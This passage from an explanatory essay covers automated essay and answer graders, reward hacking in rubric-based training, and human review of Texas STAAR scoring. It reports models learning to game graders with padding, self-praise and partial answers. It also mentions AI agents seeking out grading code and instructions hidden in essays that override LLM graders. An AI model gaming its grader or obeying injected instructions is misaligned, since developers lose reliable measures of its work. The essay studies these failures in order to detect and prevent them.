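ETS responded with a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. They trained a program to tell these from genuine essays with similar e-rater scores, using the features e-rater already measures. They then tried it on essays it had not seen:

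| Essays | Number | Flagged as BABEL |
|---|---|---|
| BABEL essays | 21,851 | 21,851 |
| Genuine essays with similar e-rater scores | 19,409 | 0 |
| A large sample of real exam essays | 434,656 | 90 |

The paper's abstract gives 76 instead of 90, but 76 covers only one of the five writing tasks. Either way, the detector flagged about 2 real essays in 10,000. Of the 90 flagged essays, human raters had already judged 58 unscorable, given 31 a score of 1, and given one a score of 2. A flag only sends an essay to a person, so the detector does very little harm to honest students.

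The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because BABEL uses such rare words that its essays did not overlap with genuine ones at all on e-rater's vocabulary measure. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one kind of gaming, and that a little nonsense in a sensible essay would be harder to spot. They also tried a more general test, which measures how closely an essay's words relate to each other in meaning. It separated the two kinds of essay well on four tasks, but much less well on a task in which students compare two sources.

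Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can, however, memorise long words and pad their paragraphs. The detector leaves e-rater's scoring unchanged, and in ETS's own results a newer version of e-rater still gave most BABEL essays a 5 on two of the five tasks.

Perelman is right about the scoring, although the detector and the human marker together protect the exam from this trick. It is less clear how much a real student could gain. When ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones, between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Other ETS researchers found that e-rater marked GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did, and suggested that memorised passages might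 be one reason.

AI-written essays have since exposed the same weakness. In *AI-assisted Writing*, Hao (2026) reports that e-rater gives them higher marks than human raters do. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), the study behind that report, human raters gave 32% of the essays from an early Llama model a 1, while e-rater gave 44% of them a 4. Hao, who works at ETS, does not consider e-rater flawed. It learned from human essays, in which good grammar and organisation usually accompany good reasoning, but that link does not hold for AI-written essays. A nonsense detector would not help, because these essays make sense. ETS can keep AI tools out of a supervised exam, so the problem mainly affects work that students do at home.

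### Building a set of test answers

A developer can write gaming answers before the grader goes into use, because the right mark for each is easy to work out. A small set for the programming exercise might look like this:

| Kind | Test answer | Right mark out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | A blank file | 0 |
| Off-topic | A function that returns the largest number, with no comment | 0 |
| Padded | The second-last-item function, with its comment repeated twenty times | 1 |
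| Keyword-filled | The second-last-item function, with a comment claiming that it removes repeats and returns None for short lists | 0 |

The padded answer should earn the same point for its explanation as the original. The keyword-filled answer should lose that point because its comment describes something the code does not do. A grader that relies on the comment without checking the code might award all three points.

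Test essays need more care, because crude ones are too easy to catch. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) kept the first and last sentences on topic and replaced the paragraphs between them. In *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), three testing experts and 20 potential candidates tried to fool scoring engines used by a language-testing company. The study's detectors found only about half of the essays that repeated part of the question or contained some bad grammar. Honest candidates often repeat part of the question too, so a stricter detector would flag some of their essays.

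The National Board of Medical Examiners, which tests American medical students, measured how often gaming worked on ACTA, its short-answer engine. ACTA finds the most similar answer that people have already marked and copies its mark. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, tried three tricks that a student who did not know the diagnosis might use. They then added gaming answers, marked as wrong, to ACTA's training data. The table shows the false pass rates:

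| Trick | Before | After training on all three tricks | After training on the other two only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| A summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Several diagnoses at once, one of them right | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

The last column matters most because it simulates a trick nobody expected. The training carried over to two of the tricks but did not protect against copied words. ACTA was very accurate on real answers before and after training, so testing it only on those would not have revealed that listing several diagnoses worked nearly half the time.

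Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as the grader, with 100 answers of each kind. It passed 1% of the lists, 3% of the summaries and 11% of the answers made of copied words. The trick that worked best on ACTA worked least often on GPT-4, so a developer who changes graders should run the whole set again.

Language models do seem to resist some of the old tricks. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that meaningless padding did not raise marks from a scoring system based on a language model, and that repeating text generally lowered them. But language models have weaknesses of their own. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that answers with almost no content could earn false passes from graders that had been given the reference answer. Adding such answers to a grader's training data greatly reduced the problem, but asking it to reason first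 did not reliably help. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* found that instructions to the grader hidden in an essay can override its real instructions if the developer has not guarded against this.

A small test with no false passes is weak evidence that a grader is hard to game. If a grader passes none of 100 answers written to game it, its false pass rate on such answers could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable for a class of thirty students, but a model in training makes far more attempts.

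### When the student is a model in training

In a typical method of training on a grader's marks, a model writes several answers to each question, the grader marks them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. One medical experiment described below used 12,519 questions and went through them five times, with 16 answers to each question every time, so the grader marked about a million answers. At that scale, a trick that works once in a thousand answers would earn a reward about a thousand times.

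Suppose a model writes the second-last-item function 16 times, and one version includes the comment "handles repeated values". If the grader gives that version an extra point without checking the claim, training makes the comment more common. The next group may contain three versions with the comment, and eventually nearly every answer will have it. This can happen without the model intending to deceive the grader. AI agents have also sought out the grading code during evaluations.

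AI researchers call this "reward hacking", and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured it on medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with this reward:

reward = (weights of desirable criteria marked met + absolute weights of undesirable criteria marked absent) ÷ sum of all absolute weights

For example, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the likely illness, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor and −2 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that names the illness, omits the advice and avoids the unsafe dose earns (5 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.7. A blank answer earns 0.2 because it doesn't recommend an unsafe dose. The rubrics in the experiment had only positive weights, and most of their criteria required the answer to include something.

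One model trained on marks from GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, and another on marks from GPT-OSS-120B, a strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues also had a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose verdicts never affected the training. Every 25 training steps, they looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had not at the previous check. They then calculated:

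rejected share = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

| Training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Rejected share, medicine | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% in medicine, 75.8% in science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% in both | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

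By the end of the medical training with the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of what the model had apparently just learned. In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, that share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The 65% is the share of new credits that were false, not the share of all the model's credits. New credits are cases where the grader changed its verdict, and some of those changes are random. As the model runs out of real improvements, random changes and false passes make up a larger share of the new credits, even if the grader is no easier to fool than before.

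A separate test suggests that the answers did get worse. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the score of the medical model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316, close to its peak of 0.319. Meanwhile, the weak grader's own scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only those would have seen steady progress.

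The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using macro-F1, a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only about three to seven points behind the panel on ordinary answers, so this comparison gave little indication of what happened in training. The experts' verdicts covered answers by older GPT-4 models, so the panel's accuracy on answers shaped by that training is unknown.

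An AI model sorted the 53,447 false credits from the four main training runs into three types. The examples here are illustrations:

| Type | Share | Example of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as all of it | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three symptoms, and the answer lists two |
| The grader fills in something unstated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a treatment and the reason for it, and the answer gives only the treatment |
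| A related statement counts as the required one | 29.4% | The criterion asks which part of the blood increases in pregnancy, and the answer says that pregnancy affects the blood |

The first type is the partial satisfaction that Peng and colleagues found in RuVerBench. The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of the three types was nearly the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. So developers can write test answers of all three types before training starts.

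### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect grader would not stop all gaming. A function could meet all three criteria of the programming exercise and still reorder the list it receives, which might break another part of the program that relies on the original order. The grader would be right to award three points, because the rubric does not mention changing the list's order.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such omissions by comparing the original medical model with the one trained on the strong grader's marks. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the original's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

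| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a warning, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, and they met far more of the criteria for including something but slightly fewer of those for avoiding faults. Each added sentence was another chance to earn credit, with little penalty if it was wrong.

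The graders in the second comparison also had a general rubric, with different priorities, so the contrast is not simply between grading with a rubric and grading without one. They were told to rate five qualities, pay special attention to false claims, and prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. Those instructions were bound to penalise the trained model's style. No human compared the answers. The fall in factual correctness is still worrying, since a medical answer with more errors is worse under any sensible standard.

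The drop was much smaller on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight concerned faults to avoid. The overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. This fits the explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric, so they have not shown that the balance caused the decline.

### Detecting gaming during training

The most direct way to detect gaming is to have a stronger grader mark a sample at regular intervals, and to stop when its marks fall while the training grader's keep rising. This is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no second grader. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric:

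gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, and moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four main runs, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest marks, while the weak grader's marks peaked at or near the end of training. With the weak medical grader, stopping where the gap was smallest would have left the panel's marks at most 0.13% below their peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for following the training grader.

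In real training, nobody knows exactly when gaming starts, which makes detectors hard to test. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with CHERRL, a training setup with a known flaw in the grader:

reward = ordinary mark + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer contained a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a particular format, blessings and self-praise. Wang and colleagues tried each on two sets of tasks with a small Qwen model, and gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. It started as early as step 68, with blessings in medical answers, and as late as step 478, with self-praise in instruction-following tasks.

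The model generally started using a feature sooner if its good answers already tended to contain it, because ordinary training then made the feature more common too. Self-praise was rarer in good answers and took the longest to become common, but it did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with no added bonus and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

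Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent the training records without telling it about the bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, looked for a new habit, and narrowed down when it began. It found the start of gaming in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step by itself, missed three of the six. One self-praising answer may look harmless, and the problem becomes obvious only when nearly every later answer praises itself too. All six runs contained gaming, so this result does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Real graders also have several weaknesses at once, and those weaknesses are subtler than a fixed bonus for self-praise.

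### Making the reward harder to game

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random selection of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. They remove the same criteria for every answer to a question so that the marks remain comparable. An answer that is better in many ways usually keeps its lead, but one that is better on only a single criterion has no advantage when that criterion is removed.

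They trained models on GPT-4o-mini's marks and tested them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader that costs about twenty times as much to use. Without dropout, the largest medical model reached its best score with Claude around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's marks kept rising. The table gives Claude's average marks for the largest models between steps 400 and 600, with the best mark of the ordinary run for comparison:

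| Training | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria removed | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria removed | 30.1% | 57.4% |
| Best mark with the full rubric | 31.2% | 67.5% |

Across three model sizes, the largest gains were 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. In the medical tests, removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. So did instead giving more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differed most.

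Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. On ResearchQA, the largest model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. But a developer needs a stronger grader or another reliable signal to recognise the peak, so dropout is most useful as protection against stopping too late. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

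Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being absent, both are absent only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and improved results in both subjects at every model size. But neither version can add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training begins. One AI model writes an answer with a serious fault, aiming to get full marks under the current rubric. The grader checks whether it gets full marks, and another model checks whether the fault is real. A third model then revises the rubric. The revision counts only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the sound criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

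In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location. For the programming exercise, an attacker might submit the function that rearranges its input, and the repair would add "leaves the original list unchanged" to the rubric.

Yang and colleagues tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. A grader using them chose the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model had written in one go. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing out faulty answers. The average rubric grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one set of questions, so the improvement came from better criteria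 rather than more of them.

Models trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. On one test that corrects for answer length, a small Qwen model's win rate was 15.6% before training, 22.8% after training with the best rival's rubrics and 24.3% after training with the repaired ones. The evidence that repair reduces gaming is indirect, because GPT-4.1 judged these results and Yang and colleagues, unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, did not count false credits during training. The repair also depends on AI models to recognise faults. If they mistake a sound answer for a faulty one, the new criterion will penalise good work throughout training.

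## Human review of a grader in use, and what is lost without it

A grader can pass every test before it goes into use and still go wrong afterwards. Students may answer a new question in unexpected ways, human markers may grow harsher as they tire, and a company may replace the language model behind an AI grader. Testing organisations therefore have people keep checking marks while scoring is under way.

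### Checks during live scoring

The simplest check is to mix answers whose marks are already settled into the marking queue, as English exam boards do. For an AI grader, one such answer could be the second-last-item function from the programming exercise. If the grader suddenly gives it three points instead of one, the grader needs checking.

A few misses can be bad luck, so an organisation has to decide how many should prompt it to step in. Suppose a marker normally gets 90% of these answers right and sees 20 of them a day. Five or more misses would happen by chance on about 4% of days. If the marker's accuracy fell to 70%, they would happen on 76% of days. A limit of five would therefore usually catch the drop within two days, and would rarely flag a marker who was still 90% accurate. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, a guide from ETS (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues,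 2021), advises that no single threshold suits every test, because the right one depends on how people use the scores and what harm could follow.

Re-marking answers whose marks are already settled mainly shows whether the marker has changed. An unchanged language model gives much the same marks to the same answers every week, so this check would not show that students had started writing something new. To detect that, people have to mark a fresh random sample of current work. If two people mark part of the sample separately, the organisation also learns how far human markers agree. People can also check selected answers, either because the scoring system refers them as doubtful or because students or schools appeal against the marks.

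### How Texas scores its exams

The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) test students from third grade through high school and help determine each school's public rating. In December 2023 the state began using an automated engine to score open-ended answers. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the human work that comes first. Educators score sample answers from a trial of each question and agree on "anchor" answers that set the boundaries between scores. Human scorers study the anchors, practise on other answers and must pass a qualifying set. The engine is trained on human scores of the trial answers. Scorers pass any answer the rubric doesn't cover to a supervisor, according to slides by the Texas Education Agency (2023).

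The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, covers 9.69 million answers to 16 short questions and 8 essay questions. The engine processed every answer, and a set of rules determined whose score would count:

| Kind of answer | Share of short answers | Share of essays | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, too short, mostly copied or similar | 1.8% | 10.0% | Automatic zero |
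| Random sample | 9.8% | 9.0% | Human |
| Unusual words or an unusual engine score | 1.6% | 3.7% | Human expert |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% | Human |
| All others | 70.5% | 60.8% | Engine |

The system finds low-confidence answers with a statistical model that predicts how likely the engine's score is to match a human one, and it refers the least certain tenth to human scorers. Many of these answers lie on the border between two scores. The share in the table is more than a tenth because two versions of the engine each referred answers.

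Human scorers do not see the engine's score, and their score becomes the final one. A second person reads a quarter of the short answers and all of the essays. If the two scores for a short answer differ at all, or the scores for an essay's ideas or its language differ by more than one point, an expert decides the score. Supervisors also re-mark a small share of the scorers' work.

Agency staff received daily reports on referrals and agreement. A few days after testing ended, the contractor, Cambium Assessment, retrained the engine on human scores from the random sample so that it reflected how students had written that spring. Cambium then rescored every answer.

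The table gives the average results for the short questions:

| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two human scorers gave the same score | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Engine and human gave the same score | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Kappa between two humans | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Kappa between engine and human | 0.86 | 0.61 |

In the random sample, the engine agreed with human scorers slightly more often than they agreed with each other. This does not make it a better judge, because it predicts the score that people are most likely to give and so adds less random error than a second person does. On the low-confidence answers, human scorers agreed with each other more often than the engine agreed with them, which suggests that the system was referring the right answers for human review.

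Essays were harder to score. The engine and the human scorers gave the same mark for ideas or for language on 49% to 61% of essays, depending on the question, and differed by more than one point on 7% to 13%. Kappa was still between 0.81 and 0.92, because most differences were small compared with the spread of marks. Agreement was similar for boys and girls, for Black, Latino and White students, for poorer students and for those still learning English, though on one short question the engine missed a target for boys and for English learners.

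These agreement figures leave out essays that automatically got a zero, because the system set them aside before it drew the random sample. That is why the sample contains 9.0% of essays instead of 10%. About 320,000 essays therefore got a zero under fixed rules, for example for having fewer than nine words or at least 80% copied text, and no person read them unless somebody asked for a rescore. Most probably deserved it, since many students wrote almost nothing, and people could check this by marking a small sample of the zeros.

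The retraining data were also easier than the exam as a whole, because most were answers on which two scorers had agreed. On answers held back from retraining, the engine's agreement on one tenth-grade question was 7.1 points below human agreement, more than the 5.25 points the contractor allowed. On the full random sample the shortfall was 4.6 points, so the question passed, but the engine had been retrained on about a quarter of that sample.

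### What the rescoring requests show

Texas schools can ask for a human to rescore an answer. *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (Menchaca, 2026, The Texas Tribune) reports 2,758 requests for the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. After the 2026 reviews, the state raised more than 13,300 scores, twice as many as the year before. The computer had first scored 58% of these answers, and people had scored the other 42%.

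Districts choose which answers to send, so 21% (13,300 of 64,489) is not the engine's error rate. *STAAR and AI*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for schools, explains that a school pays $50 if the score stays the same, and that a higher score counts towards its rating only if the request arrives in time. A district therefore has most to gain from sending a surprisingly low score that leaves a student just short of a passing mark. Dallas sent more than 5,100 tests, and 34% came back with a higher score. Another district, North East, reviewed its scores and decided that requests would not help.

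The trend fits this explanation. If corrections doubled while requests tripled, the success rate fell from about 31% to 21%, as it would if districts had started with their strongest cases. Nearly 90% of the districts that asked got at least one higher score, but this is weak evidence against the grader, because at a success rate of 21%, a district that sends 20 tests has a 99% chance of at least one success.

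A rescore is also just another human reading. In the 2024 report, two human scorers gave different marks for ideas on about 36% of essays in the random sample. If half of those differences were upwards, an equally good second reading would raise about 18% of essay marks. Schools mostly send in answers with disappointing scores, so the share that rises by chance should be higher. Some of the 13,300 changes surely corrected real mistakes, but the total does not show how many.

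The split between engine and human is equally hard to interpret. People first score about a quarter of answers, but they had given 42% of the scores that were later raised. An answer first scored by a person was about twice as likely to end up with a higher score as one first scored by the engine. But people receive the borderline answers, on which a second reader is most likely to disagree. Menchaca does not report how many requests concerned human-scored answers and how many concerned engine-scored ones, so readers cannot calculate separate success rates.

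Fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers had their scores changed. This is the most reassuring figure, but it can understate the error rate because it counts every answer that nobody rechecked as correctly scored. To estimate the error rates, experts would have to re-mark random samples of engine-scored and human-scored answers of similar difficulty, without knowing which were which.

The agency defends the system mainly on cost and speed. Its spokesperson, Jake Kobersky, said that scoring essays by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests, so the system saves roughly $5 to $6 per student. Kobersky also said that it applies human judgement "where it matters most". The agreement figures support that for the average answer, but a school appeals on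 behalf of one student, and a single point may decide whether that student gets extra lessons.

Appeals also reach only the students whose schools look for mistakes and can afford unsuccessful requests. At the 2026 success rate, a district should expect to pay about $190 in fees for each score it gets raised. A systematic review avoids this bias because nobody has to request it. *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (Menchaca, 2026) describes an annual check in which content experts rescored answers consisting of a number, a word or a short phrase. About 27,200 students gained credit, roughly twice the number of scores raised on request. The engine had scored none of these answers, so the figure does not measure its accuracy.

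### How much selective review saves

The Texas referral rules are also a test of selective review, in which people read only the answers that a machine is most likely to get wrong. The published figures allow a rough estimate of what such review leaves behind:

disagreement left = (overall disagreement − share referred × disagreement among referred answers) ÷ (1 − share referred)

On short answers in the random sample, the engine and the human scorers disagreed 12.9% of the time. Outside that sample, and not counting blank or unusual answers, the system referred about 19% of answers to human scorers for low confidence, and they disagreed with the engine on 27.5% of those. The referred answers therefore account for about 5.2 of the 12.9 percentage points (0.19 × 27.5). Reading a fifth of the answers removed about 40% of the disagreements, twice as many as checking the same number at random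 would have removed. A human scorer would still have given a different score on about 9.5% of the answers left to the engine ((12.9 − 5.2) ÷ 0.81).

Not all of those differences are errors, because two people also disagree on 15% of short answers. Referral doesn't always produce a correct score either, because it replaces the engine's score with a person's, usually a single person's, on the answers where people disagree most.

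Other results are less encouraging. When Deng and colleagues tested repeated votes, they set aside about 14% of school science answers, but nearly a fifth of the accepted grades were still wrong. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six AI graders mark 28 university exams in discrete mathematics. With a strict prompt, the average error in a student's total ranged from 12.5 to 18.4 points. A prompt that gave more partial credit reduced it to between 8.0 and 13.8 points. However, the grader with the smallest error under the generous prompt ranked students less accurately than it had under the strict one. Its correlation with human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34.

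Sapkota and Murshed propose a review queue for such a grader. A second AI system would compare answers in small random groups and flag similar reasoning that had earned different marks, scores that did not fit the rubric, and missing output. An instructor would then review the flagged cases, most serious first. Comparing answers could reveal unfair treatment that a confidence value for one answer would miss. But Sapkota and Murshed did not test the queue, so it is unclear how many exams the instructor would have to read or how many errors would remain. With average errors this large, the queue might contain most of the class. Checking for missing output is also useful, since one grader returned usable marks for only 27 of the 28 students.

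Selective review catches a machine's mistakes only if something flags them as doubtful. Rao and Callison-Burch found that other AI graders nearly always repeated one grader's most confident errors, so neither low confidence nor disagreement between graders would have sent those cases to a person. Texas's random sample can catch such errors because it includes answers the engine scored with high confidence.

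An organisation can also choose which answers to recheck by what depends on their scores. Texas automatically rescored essays, free of charge, when a student was one point short of the next performance level. Rechecking these essays finds no more errors per hour of reading than a random check might, but the errors it finds are the ones that change a student's result. It can only help students just below a cutoff, so those who passed by one undeserved point still pass.

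Reviewers should not see the machine's mark before giving their own if their marks will be used to check the machine. Texas hides the machine's mark from its reviewers. In the Munich system for software diagrams, human graders start from the AI's draft feedback. This can save time and catch obvious mistakes, but a draft that a grader accepts is weaker evidence of quality than matching marks that a person and a machine gave independently.

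### Four jobs that people do

In all these programmes, people write the standard, supply the trusted marks, settle disputes and hear appeals. When the work comes from an AI system, each job becomes difficult for its own reasons.

People can write a standard if they know what a good result would be, which takes less skill than producing one. Someone who cannot program can still require a function that finds the second-largest number to return 3 for the list 5, 5, 3. The hard part is thinking of every requirement. The Texas educators draw their boundaries from hundreds of real student answers, and supervisors rule on the occasional answer that the rubric does not cover. A developer with a new and stronger AI system has few earlier answers to learn from, and the system may fail in ways that no student or older model has. The standard then needs continual repair by people who can recognise the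 new faults.

Nobody can read a million answers from a training run, but a few hundred well-chosen ones are enough to measure common errors. This is because the precision of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of answers. A sample this small can easily miss rare errors, however. If one answer in a thousand contains a dangerous fault, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none.

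The length of the records is a bigger obstacle than their number. The coding records in RuVerBench average the equivalent of about 37,000 words of ordinary text. At 250 words a minute, one record takes about two and a half hours to read, and 400 records take about 1,000 hours. A large company can pay for that, but marking a new set every time it changes the model, the prompt or the rubric would slow its work considerably, so it is tempted to keep using old marks for new work.

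Skill is the hardest limit on human review, because trusted marks require someone who can tell good work from bad. Hiring more people who lack that skill adds nothing. It helps that checking work is often easier than producing it. In *TheoPhysEval*, the physicists could find the mistakes in their own solutions once an AI system's answers gave them reason to look.

Two graders may disagree about what a criterion means or about a fact, and people will be able to settle the first kind of dispute for longer. If the graders disagree about whether a one-line comment "explains the method", the instructor settles it by deciding what the criterion requires. No AI system can know the answer better, because there is no answer until the instructor decides. If they disagree about whether a function crashes on a certain list, a person's ruling is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. A developer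 can ask each grader for its evidence, and a person may be able to compare two short pieces of evidence without reading the whole record. If both graders make the same mistake, however, there is no dispute to prompt a person to check.

Student appeals are the part of human review with the least obvious replacement. A student knows what an answer was meant to say, sees the mark and has a reason to object. An AI model in training does none of this. If the grader wrongly fails a sound answer, training makes such answers rarer, and no one complains. Students rarely report answers that were wrongly passed, so an AI developer without appeals mainly loses reports of answers that were wrongly failed.

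AI companies can still challenge how a benchmark grades their models. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified by examining tasks that its own model kept failing, much as a Texas district examines its students' low scores. Companies have money and reputation at stake, so they will keep challenging unfair tests and leaving alone the tests that their models pass too easily. People who use the work can also complain. A programmer will notice code that crashes, although a patient may never learn that an AI system's advice was wrong. These complaints arrive late and are about the work, so someone still has to trace them back to the grader.

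### When judging is expensive and when nobody can do it

Developers often give "humans cannot check this" as a reason for using an AI grader, but the phrase covers very different situations:

| Work | What a human judgement would take | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A million short answers from a training run | A minute or so for each | Number |
| One coding record in RuVerBench | About two and a half hours of reading | Time |
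| A research problem in physics | Up to about a day of a world expert's time | Scarce skill |
| Advice whose results appear in ten years | A ten-year wait | No evidence yet |
| An argument that no expert can follow | More than anyone can do | Ability |

A developer can solve the first three problems by spending money, at least for a sample. A developer who faces one of them and has no trusted marks has chosen not to pay for them, and should say so. Spending more does not solve the last two problems. The developer can pay for more opinions about the ten-year advice, but they may all be wrong.

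A developer can sometimes make an impossible review possible, though expensive, by asking for the work in a different form. *TheoPhysEval* asked for numbers instead of formulas partly to make the answers easier to compare. Experts may be able to check a long argument if its author divides it into steps that different experts can each follow, although they could still miss a flaw in how the steps fit together. As AI systems improve, however, their work may become too long or too unfamiliar for experts who could check it a year earlier.

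Physicians who judged HealthBench answers agreed with each other on some subjects only slightly more often than if they had guessed at random. Vague criteria may explain part of this disagreement. Better wording would reduce that part, but it would not help wherever physicians disagree because medicine has no settled answer.

### If human markers were never reliable

An obvious objection is that education never had perfect marks either. Human markers are inconsistent, sometimes badly so. Of the STAAR answers whose scores were later raised, 42% had first been scored by people. On this view, developers who lack reliable human marks for AI output are missing something that schools also lacked, though schools believed they had it.

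The objection is right about individual markers, but the routine combines their judgements, which can reduce errors. When two people judge a yes-or-no criterion and a third decides where they differ, the result is the same as a majority vote of three. If each person is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final marks are wrong on 2.8% of answers instead of 10%. The organisation can also use how often the first two differ to estimate how unreliable they are.

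Combining several human markers' judgments helps only when the markers are right more often than not, as with repeated votes from an AI grader. Human markers of school essays mostly are. But people could be wrong more often than right about faulty but persuasive work, which training against a flawed grader tends to produce. When no expert can follow an argument, nobody knows how often the markers are right. Agreement among them would not show how accurate they are, because markers misled by the same argument will agree with each other.

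The objection also relies on the false assumption that all marks measure the same kind of thing. The mark for an essay's ideas largely reflects what trained readers think of those ideas. If such readers stopped marking, an engine could keep reproducing their past opinions, but there would be nothing to check it against as essays and tastes changed. Whether a function returns 3 for 5, 5, 3 does not depend on anyone's opinion, so running the function can completely replace the human marker. Medical recommendations and security reviews are more difficult cases. They can be right or wrong whatever people think of them, but often the only way to find out in time is to ask someone who understands them.

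## Estimating a grader's accuracy without trusted marks

A developer without trusted marks can still learn something about a grader's accuracy, but only by making an assumption, such as that planted mistakes resemble natural ones or that different graders make mistakes independently. If the assumption is false, the estimate can be badly wrong, and the developer lacks the marks that would reveal the error.

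### Work that is right or wrong by construction

Nobody has to judge a piece of work if its maker already knows the right verdict. This was true of the model solution with its check for short lists deleted, and of Lin's blank and official answer sheets. The maker can know the verdict even when no reader could work it out. For example, a developer can simulate the records of a thousand patients for whom a drug does nothing, and have an AI system analyse them. If the AI system reports that the drug works, it is wrong, and a grader that accepts the report has made a false pass.

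Planted faults also give a rough estimate of how many natural ones a grader misses. Suppose someone plants 50 faults in a large program. The grader reports 40 of them, along with 12 other faults that turn out to be real. If it finds natural faults at the same rate as planted ones, those 12 are 80% of the total, so there were 15 and it missed 3. If it finds them at half that rate, there were 30 and it missed 18.

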